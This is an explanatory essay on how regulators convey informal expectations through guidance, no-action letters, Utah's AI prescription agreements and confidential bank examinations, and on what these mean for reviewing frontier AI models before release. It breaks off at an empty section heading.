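# Informal regulatory expectations and how AI developers learn what passes

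## Rules, guidance and unwritten expectations

In June 2026, US officials asked OpenAI to release its newest model only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to an unnamed source cited in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). No published text set out the requirements the model would have to meet before OpenAI could offer it to everyone else.

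Regulators in many fields tell a firm what they want in a letter, a meeting or a phone call, and the firm adjusts, often without anyone citing a law. An informal expectation is what a regulator wants from a firm, conveyed without a binding published rule. A codified standard is a published requirement, in a law, a formal rule or a technical standard, that applies to every firm in its scope. Most industries are subject to both. Banks and drug makers have had decades of practice at interpreting informal expectations. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are learning to do so now, while the binding law on their most capable products is still new.

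### From statute to spoken comment

Several kinds of regulatory instrument are less formal than a law but more formal than a remark in a meeting. They differ in who can read them, whom they bind and what it takes to change them.

| Instrument | Who can see it | Whom it binds in law | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone | Every firm in its scope, and the agency | The legislature amends it |
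| Notice-and-comment rule | Everyone, first as a draft | Every firm in its scope, and the agency | The agency publishes a new draft and takes comments again |
| Published guidance | Everyone who can find it | Nobody outside the agency | The agency issues a new version; the law requires no comment round |
| Letter to one firm | The recipient, and others only if someone publishes it | Nobody, or the recipient alone, depending on the letter | The agency writes again |
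| Oral comment | The people in the conversation | Nobody | An official says something different, or a different official takes over |

Even a statute leaves many choices to be made in implementation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A year after it passed, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the choices California makes in implementing it will matter in the rest of the United States and abroad.

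A US agency can fill such gaps through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule becomes binding. This is slow and expensive, so agencies explain much of what they want in guidance, which sets out how they read the law or plan to use their powers but is not itself legally binding. Guidance goes by many names (bulletins, circulars, FAQs, enforcement manuals), and nobody has a complete collection. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo cites estimates that an agency's guidance runs to twenty, forty or two hundred times as many pages as its regulations.

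Letters vary more than any other item in the table. In a no-action letter, agency staff say they will not recommend enforcement if a firm acts as it has described. An "is informed" letter from the US Commerce Department imposes a legally binding export licence requirement on only the firm that receives it.

Even a general, written text is not always public. The White House finalized a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it as open questions.

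### Binding in law and binding in practice

US law lets agencies issue guidance without notice and comment on the understanding that a firm may depart from it and the agency will consider the firm's case with an open mind. Firms lose little from the missing comment round if agencies do this, but otherwise an agency can make rules at will by labelling them guidance, and the affected firms never get a say. Critics have accused agencies of this for decades. Courts do strike down rules disguised as guidance, but they look mainly at the wording, and a document full of "may" and "should" can still leave a firm with no practical choice but to comply.

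Nobody can fine a firm merely for ignoring guidance, but the agency that wrote the guidance usually also decides the firm's applications, inspects its premises or brings cases against it. It does so under binding statutes that leave officials a lot of discretion. A firm that departs from guidance risks having that discretion used against it, and the risk is often not worth taking.

Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017 to learn how often this is so, and for whom. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and followed no fixed questionnaire. Career agency officials made up 26% of the interviewees, people in industry 48%, and people in non-governmental organizations (NGOs) and unions 19%. The interviews covered eight regulatory fields, none of which was AI, and experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made up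 nearly half of the interviewees. Parrillo looked only at documents that are nonbinding in principle. Parrillo (2018) told Congress that both case law and officials are inconsistent about where that category ends.

Parrillo found interviewees by starting with contacts at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure and supported the research, and asking each person for further names. This is a good way to reach people who know how a system works, but it does not produce a representative sample, so the study is much stronger on how pressure arises than on what share of firms feel it. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, praised the method as suited to the subject because guidance and long interviews are both fluid and informal.

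Parrillo's main conclusion is that the critics are right in some cases but not all. Firms often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, and agencies sometimes refuse to depart from it. The pressure on a firm depends on features of the regulatory scheme that an outsider can check in advance.

The most powerful of these is a requirement to get permission before selling. Its force grows with the value of the permission, the firm's uncertainty about getting it, the cost of a second application and the length of time the agency can delay a decision. All four are high for drug approval. A former senior FDA official gave Parrillo two rules for getting a product approved: "first, find out what FDA wants" and "second, do it and don't argue." If a company asks to run its studies differently, the agency may say that it can but that this will be "a review issue", meaning the agency will decide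 whether the studies count after the company has paid for them.

The prospect of delay alone can lead companies to follow an agency's informal wishes. Carmakers need the EPA to certify that each new model meets emissions limits. A former senior EPA official explained that a company can sue over a delay of five years but not over one or two. Because a competitor can get ahead in that time, carmakers do what the office asks. Paper mills need a new emissions permit every five years, but the old one stays valid while a timely application is pending, so they push back much harder than carmakers. Pesticide makers follow the EPA's wishes closely until it registers their product. After that, they can turn down its requests because a registration is very hard to cancel.

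Banks face another kind of pressure from supervision, which is continuing oversight by officials who can see a firm's internal information and have wide discretion over what to ask of it. The law is so complicated that every bank breaks some of it, and following guidance helps persuade a bank's examiner that a breach was an honest mistake. One lawyer recalled an examiner who criticized a bank by citing an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank decided not to fight. A consumer-finance specialist thought that antagonizing the agency might be justified for a line of business worth $100 million, but not for one worth $10 million or $20 million.

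Who reads the guidance inside the firm also matters. In large companies, it is often compliance officers and regulatory affairs staff. Many are not lawyers, and their job is to keep the agency satisfied. A former FDA attorney told Parrillo that regulatory affairs staff see disagreement with the agency as failure. The general counsel of the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline said that taking a lawyer to a scientific meeting was "like bringing a gun to a knife fight." Much of this evidence comes from lawyers, who may not judge their colleagues fairly. But the chief regulatory officer of Becton Dickinson, a medical device maker, broadly agreed, and had taken lawyers to only a handful of FDA meetings in 25 years.

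Punishment deters some firms more than others. A firm weighs the chance that the agency will notice, the cost of defending itself, the chance of losing and the size of the sanction. Health-care providers have good reason to be careful, because the government can exclude them from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and other federal programmes, and it excludes three or four thousand people and firms a year. Employers have much less reason to fear punishment over workplace safety. By a common estimate, inspectors could visit the average employer once in seventy years, and prosecutors had won only about a dozen criminal convictions between 1970 and the time of the study.

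Pressure to follow guidance is weak for most employers under workplace safety law, most non-bank financial firms, and polluters who never apply for a permit. It is also weak in general consumer protection. It is strongest for large firms that deal constantly with one agency and cannot sell without its approval.

A frontier developer facing government review before each release is more like the carmaker than the paper mill, because its new model earns little while officials deliberate and rivals continue to advance. OpenAI's explanation of its own conduct fits this comparison well. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the executive order on pre-release review described participation as voluntary. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, but it complied because it saw this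 as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks."

Some of the pressure may come from companies' fear more than from anything agencies do. Several interviewees with long experience of the FDA thought companies' worries about retaliation were overblown, and one said the reviewers deciding on a drug would not know about the company's disputes with enforcement staff. Parrillo also cites a statistical study of pollution permits in six states in the 1990s, in which firms with better compliance records got their permits faster. This is evidence that a good record helps, but the study concerns compliance with binding law rather than deference to guidance. A firm that believes in retaliation will behave much the same whether or not the belief is true.

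Parrillo disagrees with critics about agencies' motives. The legal scholar Robert Anthony, whose 1992 article shaped the debate, suspected agencies of imposing rules by stealth. Parrillo traces most of the pressure to statutes, which would push firms to follow guidance whatever officials intended. Agencies also have ordinary reasons to be rigid. When one firm gets an exception, its competitors protest or ask for the same, and journalists and legislators suspect favouritism, so it is easier to refuse everybody. Parrillo's account calls for some caution because 93 of the 135 interviewees were current or former officials, who are unlikely to describe their own work as coercion in bad faith. But the structural explanation does predict where guidance is strong and where it is weak, which would be hard to predict from bad motives.

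Parrillo's preferred remedy is "principled flexibility", in which the agency grants exceptions, publishes its written reasons, and applies the same exceptions to later, similar cases. This takes staff time, which is often scarcest at the agencies with the most requests to decide.

### When a written rule pays for itself

The alternative is to settle more questions in advance, and *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses when that is worth the money. Kaplow calls a norm a rule if its content is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and a "standard" if its content is set afterwards, as when a judge or an official decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Kaplow's "standard" is almost the opposite of a codified standard, so "open norm" is a clearer term.

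To write a rule, an agency has to investigate in advance and settle cases that may never come up. Under an open norm it investigates only the cases that do come up, but it pays for the work every time. So does each firm that has to guess, or hire someone to guess, how the official will decide. The choice therefore turns on frequency. Let W be the extra cost of writing the rule and s the saving each time someone applies it. The rule pays when the number of cases, n, satisfies

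n > W / s

In a hypothetical case, an agency reviews AI models before release. A detailed rule would cost $9 million more to write than a general instruction to make models safe, but it would save $450,000 on each review. The rule would break even after 20 reviews ($9,000,000 / $450,000), which would take two years at ten releases a year. If models changed so fast that the agency had to rewrite the rule every year at the same cost, each version would cost $9 million and save only $4.5 million, so the rule would never pay for itself.

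This result depends on the number of releases and on whose savings are counted. Even an annual rewrite would be worthwhile with more than 20 releases a year. It would also be worthwhile with fewer if a clear text reduced developers' cost of waiting. If it saved them $1.35 million per release (another invented figure), the total saving per release would rise to $1.8 million and the break-even point would fall from 20 releases to five, well below the number in a single year. An agency that considers only its own budget will overlook developers' savings and write too few rules.

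Kaplow adds that firms are more likely to act on a rule when they can find out cheaply what it requires, whereas an open norm may influence them only through a costly and unreliable guess. Kaplow also argues that the familiar objection to rules, that they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct, confuses when a law's content is decided with how detailed it is. A crude rule will make these errors more often than a subtle open norm, but an agency can also write a subtle rule if it is willing to pay for one.

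An informal expectation fits this scheme awkwardly because the firm may learn what the agency wants before acting, as with a rule, but the agency has worked out the answer for only one case, as with an open norm. If that answer stays in a private letter, the next firm and its reviewers must pay for the same inquiry again. Parrillo's published exceptions would save some of that money because each one settles a class of future cases, and together they gradually come to work like a rule.

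### Four tests for comparing instruments

Codified standards and informal expectations differ in adaptability as well as cost. Adaptability matters a great deal in AI because requirements may need to change quickly when the facts do, such as when a model gains a new capability. An official can change an oral comment the same afternoon, while changing a statute may take years.

Consistency means that two firms in the same position get the same answer. Private letters do little to ensure this, because neither firm can read the other's and complain about the difference. Adaptability often conflicts with consistency, since an agency that revises its view every month will treat March's applicant differently from April's, even if it is trying to be fair.

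Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees at the public's expense. Parrillo's discussion of lenient guidance, in which an agency signals that it will go easy on some conduct, points to one way this can happen. The people the law protects seldom take part in proceedings about a single firm, so often nobody there argues for stricter treatment. A public comment round gives them at least one opportunity to do so, although firms with money and staff will usually make better use of it.

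A developer games a regulator's test when it satisfies the test without achieving its purpose. Published thresholds make this easier because a developer can build a model that falls just below them. Unpublished criteria are harder to target, but in a private negotiation the developer knows far more than the official about its model and costs, and it can give a slanted account of what is feasible.

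## No-action letters and other permissions given to one firm

A firm that cannot tell whether the law allows its plan can ask the regulator before acting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale and trading of investments, has answered such questions for decades, and its no-action letters are the best-known permissions given to single firms. Two other authorities have since tried similar arrangements for products that use machine learning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, gave letters to the lender Upstart, and Utah signs agreements with companies whose AI systems prescribe medicines.

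### From request to published letter

Requests for no-action letters can raise very narrow questions. BirchBioMed had sold securities under Regulation A, an exemption that lets smaller companies raise money from the public with less paperwork, and it wanted to stop filing the reports the exemption requires. It had no Regulation A securities outstanding after offering to undo the sales, but it failed one technical condition for stopping. As Today's General Counsel reported in *Staff No-Action Letter Highlights Renewed Focus On SEC Regulation A* (2025), SEC staff replied on June 30, 2025 that they would not recommend enforcement if the company stopped anyway.

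A request starts with a letter, usually from the firm's lawyer, that describes the plan and the legal problem. The SEC's *Division of Investment Management Submission Form for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* instructs the writer to name the companies involved and give the exact subsection of the statute. Staff want lawyers to research existing legal authorities first. The law firm Cooley's *New Online Submission Procedure for No-Action and Interpretive Requests* explains that staff do not answer letters about unnamed companies or hypothetical situations.

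Because the regulator will not discuss hypotheticals, a firm can find out whether its own plan is acceptable, but it cannot describe five versions and ask which is the boldest that would pass. A lawyer who wants to know the limits of what would pass has to compare letters to many firms.

SEC staff answer many questions without issuing a letter. A lawyer who fills in the SEC's *Corporation Finance Request Form for Interpretive Advice and Other Assistance* can expect a phone call within one business day. The staff have collected some of their oral answers in a public manual, with a warning that these positions may change without notice.

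When a firm requests a letter, staff may phone its lawyer with questions, and the lawyer may add facts, narrow the plan or offer extra safeguards. Each revision changes what staff are judging, so some of the most useful information about their views is in drafts and phone calls. If a refusal looks likely, the firm can withdraw its request.

Under the SEC's *Procedures Applicable to Requests for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* (1980), staff who reply in writing can endorse the incoming letter instead of writing their own account of the facts. This saves staff time, but the public record of the case is then largely the firm's description of itself.

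According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a firm may ask SEC staff to keep its letter confidential for a limited period. If staff intend to refuse that request, the firm has 30 days to withdraw the letter. If it does, staff send no reply and the letter stays unpublished in the SEC's files.

Withdrawals make the published letters a biased sample. Suppose ten firms ask about similar plans, and staff would approve six and refuse four. Three of the four hear by phone that staff will likely refuse, and they withdraw. The public file then contains six approvals and one refusal, an approval rate of 86% when the true rate was 60%. The next firm also can't read the three missing cases, which were probably near the line and would have been the most informative.

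### What a letter protects against

In a no-action letter, an agency's staff promise not to recommend enforcement action against a firm for particular conduct. In *Division of Investment Management* (SEC, 2025), its list of changed and withdrawn letters, the SEC explains that staff letters have no legal force and that the commission has neither approved nor disapproved their content. Firms still value the letters because the agency that would bring a case is unlikely to take an investigation far when its own staff have said in writing that they see no reason for one.

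A no-action letter applies only to the plan the firm described. If the firm described that plan inaccurately or changed it afterwards, the letter does not cover what it is actually doing.

A no-action letter also does not stop anyone else from suing. Wal-Mart left a shareholder's proposal out of its 2014 proxy statement, the document on which shareholders base their votes, after SEC staff had given it a favourable letter. The shareholder, Trinity Wall Street, sued. Cal Corporate Law's *Should Judicial Deference To The SEC Be Strong, Weak or Non-Existent?* (2014) reported that a federal judge agreed to hear the claim even though the annual meeting had already taken place. An appeals court ruled for Wal-Mart in 2015, after months of litigation.

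### How private answers become precedent

A no-action letter formally applies to the firm that asked for it, but competitors and their lawyers read it too. Truth on the Market's *Legal Status of the SEC's Manual of Publicly Available Telephone Interpretations* (2006) describes widespread reliance on the letters, even though the SEC has said they are not official expressions of its views. On many small points of securities law, firms have nothing else to rely on. A firm whose plan closely matches one described in a published letter can often go ahead without asking the SEC.

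Other firms reading a no-action letter have difficulty knowing which facts mattered. BirchBioMed had no Regulation A securities outstanding, so a company with three remaining investors could not be sure of getting the same answer. Parrillo's "principled flexibility" would require the agency to explain its exceptions, but an agency that briefly endorses someone else's letter explains very little.

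Courts also differ on how much legal weight the letters carry. Institutional investors challenged a letter in which staff had changed their reading of the rule on shareholder proposals, and a federal appeals court held that no-action letters are nonbinding and so do not need notice and comment, according to Go Syfert's summary of *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (1995). But the legal scholar Donna Nagy, in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (1998), found that many courts accept the staff's interpretation as definitive without analysing the statute or rule for themselves.

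Nagy argues that legal doctrine does not justify this automatic deference and proposes a framework for examining a letter before relying on it. Courts have strong reasons to examine letters first, since only the requesting firm has to make an argument and staff do not speak for the commission. If courts defer anyway, they can decide a dispute between people who never wrote to the SEC by relying on an interpretation that skipped public comment because it was not binding.

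In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of adopting an agency's reading. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026) describes an order in which a federal appeals court applied that ruling to the SEC and threw out a finding of liability under the law on investment advisers. If judges owe no deference to the commission's reading of a statute, they probably owe none to its staff's reading either. That helps firms when a letter is unfavourable, but makes a favourable letter less useful against a private plaintiff.

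Companies have long asked SEC staff for letters confirming that they may leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot. The lawyers Grannis, Ho and colleagues (2025) reported that in November 2025 staff announced they would largely stop answering these requests for the season from October 2025 to September 2026. Staff cited a shortage of resources caused by a recent government shutdown, the many securities registrations they had to review, and the large body of guidance companies already had. A company that still wanted a letter could state that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, and staff would reply based on that statement without assessing it.

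The third reason in effect makes old letters precedent. This is reasonable for questions that staff have answered many times, but it is little help to a company with a new kind of proposal. That company has to decide for itself, and a shareholder who disagrees may have to go to court, as Trinity did.

SEC staff were more willing to write letters about crypto assets. In September 2025, they told DoubleZero, which pays the operators of its data network in its own token, that they would not recommend enforcement if it distributed those tokens without registering them as securities. In December, they gave a letter to the Depository Trust Company, the central depository for US securities, for a service that records ownership as blockchain tokens. That letter lapses three years after the service starts.

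### The Upstart letters

Upstart's difficulty was closer to the one AI developers face. It used machine learning to decide who should get an unsecured personal loan and at what price, and its model drew on alternative data, which traditional credit scores leave out. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other traits. A model that uses none of these traits can still disadvantage a group if its other variables are correlated with them.

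The CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter in 2017, the first under a new policy, and described its conditions in *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation* (CFPB). The letter was specific to Upstart's circumstances and did not endorse any variable or modelling technique. Upstart had to report lending and compliance information regularly, partly so that the bureau could learn how such models affect borrowers.

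In August 2019, the bureau published results from Upstart's tests. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional comparison model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. The tests showed no disparities by race, sex or age that required further analysis under the compliance plan. The figures are encouraging, but they came from Upstart, which had the most to gain from them, and they don't cover later versions of the model.

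The bureau issued a second letter, with a three-year term, on November 30, 2020. It gave stronger protection than an SEC staff letter because the bureau itself promised not to act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), while the letter was in effect, the bureau would not make supervisory findings or bring enforcement actions against Upstart over credit discrimination or under its authority over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In return, Upstart had to tell the bureau about any significant change to the model before implementing it.

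That duty led to the end of the arrangement. On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add many new variables, and the bureau replied that it needed enough time to evaluate them rigorously. Upstart then asked the bureau to end the letter's term immediately, and the bureau issued an order doing so on June 8. From then on Upstart could change its model without the bureau's review, but it no longer had the bureau's promise and remained subject to the same lending laws as everyone else.

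The two sides gave compatible explanations. Upstart said it had to keep its model accurate during rapid economic change, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022). The bureau wrote that Upstart could not make time-sensitive changes if the bureau did "the appropriate level of monitoring and review." Banking Dive noted that the bureau had said a month earlier that it would put less emphasis on no-action letters and its other programme for testing products, which it judged ineffective. Upstart may also have valued its letter less once the bureau had lost interest in the whole policy.

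Upstart could give up its no-action letter because it did not need the letter to lend. A carmaker waiting for an emissions certificate does not have that option, nor does a developer that needs officials to agree before it can release a model.

### Permission for a model that keeps changing

The conflict between Upstart and the bureau follows from the design of the letter, and simple arithmetic shows how bad it can get. Let r be the time one review takes and d the time between significant changes. If the firm runs its old model during each review, the share of its time that it spends on a model it already wants to replace is

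r / d

With an eight-week review and a change every quarter (13 weeks), the share is 62%. If r is longer than d, the backlog keeps growing until the firm makes changes less often or the agency reviews several changes together. More reviewers would help, but an agency can seldom hire them as fast as a firm can retrain a model.

The agency can instead ask the firm to report only significant changes, as the CFPB did. The firm then decides first which changes are significant, and a firm in a hurry has an incentive to call a change minor. Small changes can also add up to a very different model without any one of them requiring a notice.

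An agency can also limit what the system does and let the company change how it works. A lender might have to keep gaps in approval rates between groups below a stated level, whichever model it used. The agency would spend less time reviewing variables, but it would discover a harmful change only after the lender had used the new model on some applicants. So this works best where officials can measure the harm quickly and the firm can reverse it, which is easier with a wrongly refused loan than with a dangerous prescription.

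### Utah's agreements

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company if the agency responsible for the rule also signs the agreement. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) requires each agreement to specify limits on the system's use, safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reporting. An agreement lasts at most 12 months, with up to two extensions of 12 months each. The office must audit the company during that period and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

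The law also allows "joint interpretation agreements", which clarify how an existing rule applies to an AI product without setting the rule aside. Seeking one is closer to an ordinary request for legal advice.

A company seeking regulatory relief for AI in Utah has much more contact with officials than a typical applicant for an SEC no-action letter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for AI in health care. After an informal conversation, the company submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, discusses it with the office and then writes a second one of 20 to 50 pages or more. Officials and outside clinical and technical experts review the longer proposal. The company gives the office a demonstration or test version, which the office tries to break, and the two sides then negotiate the final terms.

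The office publishes its scoring rubric but may add items for a particular applicant, and it does not require a "yes" to every relevant question. It may accept a promise to build a safeguard later, or an explanation of why one would not work. Most applicants revise their proposals several times. The office publishes signed agreements with the final proposal attached and confidential parts removed, so later applicants can copy the terms it accepted but learn less about those it rejected along the way.

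Utah's first agreement on prescriptions, with Doctronic, dates from October 2025 and covers renewals of existing prescriptions for nearly 200 medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) works much like a no-action letter. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic. The promise covers only the renewals that Doctronic described in its proposal, and patients can still sue.

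In an April 2026 letter, Utah's Medical Licensing Board objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting it and argued that each refill requires clinical judgement (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that the office vets every plan and consults practising specialists. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss proposals.

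The office has also changed Doctronic's terms. Under the original plan, a physician would check renewals before they went out until the system had handled 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the test is now stricter, and each group of medicines must reach 250 prescriptions before its renewals can skip that check. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a headache medicine, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It could make these changes without amending a law, and they applied only to Doctronic.

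Nolla Health's pilot went further, because its system issues initial prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that Utah had approved it for acne treatment, at prices from $4.99 a month. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments for adults, and it does not handle severe acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. These stages differ from both Doctronic's original terms and the office's general account of pilots that start new treatments.

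| | Review before a prescription goes out | Review of every prescription afterwards | Review of a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Nolla, as ASCO AI in Oncology reported | First 100 patients | Stage of 500 patients, daily | A sample, weekly |
| The office's general account for new treatments | Every prescription, by two physicians | Weekly, after at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases | At least 10%, monthly |

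The next applicant would struggle to tell from these figures what the office requires. The office considers new treatments riskier than refills, yet Nolla's first stage, as reported, covers fewer patients than Doctronic's. There may be a good reason, since acne creams are much safer than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list, but applicants have to work it out for themselves.

The early stages also provide less evidence than they may appear to. If physicians check n cases and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 patients. Nolla reports that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, which is above the office's 95% benchmark before the pilot has produced any results. Physicians also disagree with one another, so a disagreement is not always the system's error. The office sensibly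 expects companies to publish the rate of disagreement between human reviewers for comparison.

The same calculation shows why a changing model is a problem for Utah too. If a company retrained its system after the 80th of 100 patients, only the last 20 cases would test the new version, and the possible error rate would rise to about 15%. Doctronic needs written approval to amend its proposal, but the proposal already includes regular updates and the use of clinical outcomes in training. An update can therefore comply with the agreement and still weaken the evidence that justified lighter review.

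Some of Utah's safeguards work whichever version of the product is in use. The fixed list of medicines limits how much harm a bad update can do. The office also requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. These safeguards suit a changing product better than Upstart's letter did, at least for a narrow task whose dangers doctors already understand, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent of the list of medicines.

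Utah's permission, like an SEC letter, cannot bind other authorities. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

The office wants its pilots to show whether the state's rules need changing, and in November 2026 it published a first attempt at general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language for the 2027 legislative session that would sort clinical AI by what a system does before a clinician decides. Under the draft, meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Nolla's first stage would appear to meet this definition, but its later stages would not, because physicians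 look at prescriptions only after the system has issued them.

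## How bank examiners set expectations in private

Bank examiners come on their agency's schedule, read the bank's internal records and tell the bank in confidence what to change. Unlike a firm that seeks a no-action letter, the bank doesn't choose the timing or the subject. Three federal agencies divide this work in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks whose deposits it insures. State agencies also examine state-chartered banks.

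### One examination from start to finish

A hypothetical national bank with $40 billion in assets uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a car loan. Its examiners complete a full examination every year (every 18 months for some small banks), usually as a series of narrower reviews. A few weeks before the lending review, they send a list of the documents they want, such as an inventory of the bank's models, test results, loan files, internal audit reports and board minutes. Bank staff read the list closely. If it includes, for the first time, a question about how often the bank retrains its models, they know the examiners will be looking at retraining.

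During the visit, the examiners read loan files, interview staff and compare the bank's written policies with its practices. The largest banks have dedicated teams of examiners who monitor them all year, so the examiners and the bank talk almost constantly. Examiners might find, for example, that a bank retrained its lending model twice without anyone independent testing the new versions.

Examiners write up a problem as a draft finding, which more senior officials may strengthen, soften or drop. Managers at the bank usually hear the main criticisms before the report is final, and they can correct mistakes, promise a fix or argue that the problem is minor. The visit ends with an exit meeting, and a written report follows. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told Federal Reserve staff that the criticisms in the report should not differ materially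 from those in the meeting, which suggests that they sometimes had. They also forbade vague findings and said that a typical bank employee should be able to tell from the text what is wrong and what would be acceptable.

The examiners also give the bank a confidential rating. Under a system called CAMELS, they score its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, and give it an overall score. As Daniel Tarullo explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), a low rating raises a bank's deposit insurance premiums and can require it to seek approval for new directors and senior managers. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, led the Federal Reserve's work on supervision after the 2008 financial crisis.

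For most of the past 15 years, examiners would probably have responded to the untested model with a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential written finding that the bank must correct something. An MRA carries no immediate penalty. The board discusses it, managers send the examiners a plan with dates, and the examiners check the bank's progress. Examiners often kept an MRA open after the bank had fixed the problem, to see whether the fix would last. Guynn and Williams told Federal Reserve examiners to stop doing this and instead to rely on the bank's internal auditors in most cases, close the finding promptly, and open a new one if the fix failed.

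If the bank does nothing, examiners can lower its rating or ask its board to sign a memorandum of understanding, which is still informal and usually confidential. The next steps are public orders and fines. An agency also has leverage through the permissions a bank needs. It can refuse a merger because it doubts the bank's management, and Tarullo observes that banks may deal with examiners' concerns more diligently around the time of a merger application. Parrillo found the same pressure in drug approval, but the permission a bank needs may be unrelated to what the examiners found.

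### Findings that nobody else can read

Agency rules treat examination reports, ratings and most related letters as confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the agency even when it is in the bank's own files. The bank may share this information with its directors and, within limits, its lawyers and auditors, but it needs permission to share it with most other people. Unauthorized disclosure can be a crime. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts examination reports. Defenders of this secrecy argue that news of a bad rating could start a run on a bank that would otherwise recover, and that bankers admit problems more frankly when their admissions stay private.

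Because MRAs are not public, a second bank with an untested lending model learns nothing from the first bank's MRA. It may believe its practice is normal until its own examiners object, and a more relaxed team may never object. Its lawyer can't read even a biased sample of MRAs, as a securities lawyer can with the SEC staff's answers.

Examiners can reduce this problem with a horizontal review, in which they look at the same practice at several banks. Guynn and Williams restricted these reviews at large banks to cases where a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. They also told staff to give the reviewed banks the results in confidence, including comparisons, and to judge each bank against supervisory expectations instead of its peers' best practice. Banks should learn more about where they stand from these reviews, but fewer banks will be included in them.

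The public learns even less. A bank that thinks an examiner has gone too far can complain to the agency's leaders or to a friendly member of Congress. Tarullo points out that outsiders have no comparable way to notice an examiner who is too lenient. They usually find out only after a bank has failed, when the agency's inspector general must review any failure that costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. Publishing more might help less than it seems, because examiners could write less down, and the documents would still omit any dangers they had missed.

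Regulators can publish general instructions to examiners more easily than findings about one bank. In August 2026, the OCC released its internal manual on matters requiring attention (MRAs) for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). The same month, ABA Banking Journal reported that the OCC and the FDIC were both seeking comment on proposed rules for disclosing bank information.

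### The letters about crypto

Between March 2022 and May 2023, the FDIC wrote to some banks asking them to pause their crypto-related activities or not to expand them. Many of the letters also asked for more information about the bank's plans. The FDIC's inspector general disclosed the letters in October 2023 and criticized the agency for not setting a time frame for its reviews or explaining how they would end. Without that information, a bank could answer every question and still not know whether it would get permission to go ahead.

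The texts became public only through a lawsuit. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, hired a research firm to request them, and the firm sued the FDIC in June 2024 when the agency refused. The FDIC released heavily redacted copies that December and fuller ones in January 2025 after a judge objected to the redactions. In February 2025, under new leadership, it published 175 more documents. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, a critic of the earlier policy, said that banks interested in crypto had faced repeated questions, months of silence and instructions to stop. The next month the FDIC withdrew its standing request that banks notify it before starting crypto work.

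The FDIC had reasons to be cautious. Several large crypto firms collapsed in 2022, and Signature Bank, which relied heavily on deposits from crypto customers, failed in March 2023. But an agency that needs time to study a new product can publicly announce a pause with an end date. Because the FDIC sent private letters instead, each bank had to guess whether the agency objected to that bank's plan or to crypto in general, and no one else could contest what amounted to a policy.

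### How advice on models became a requirement

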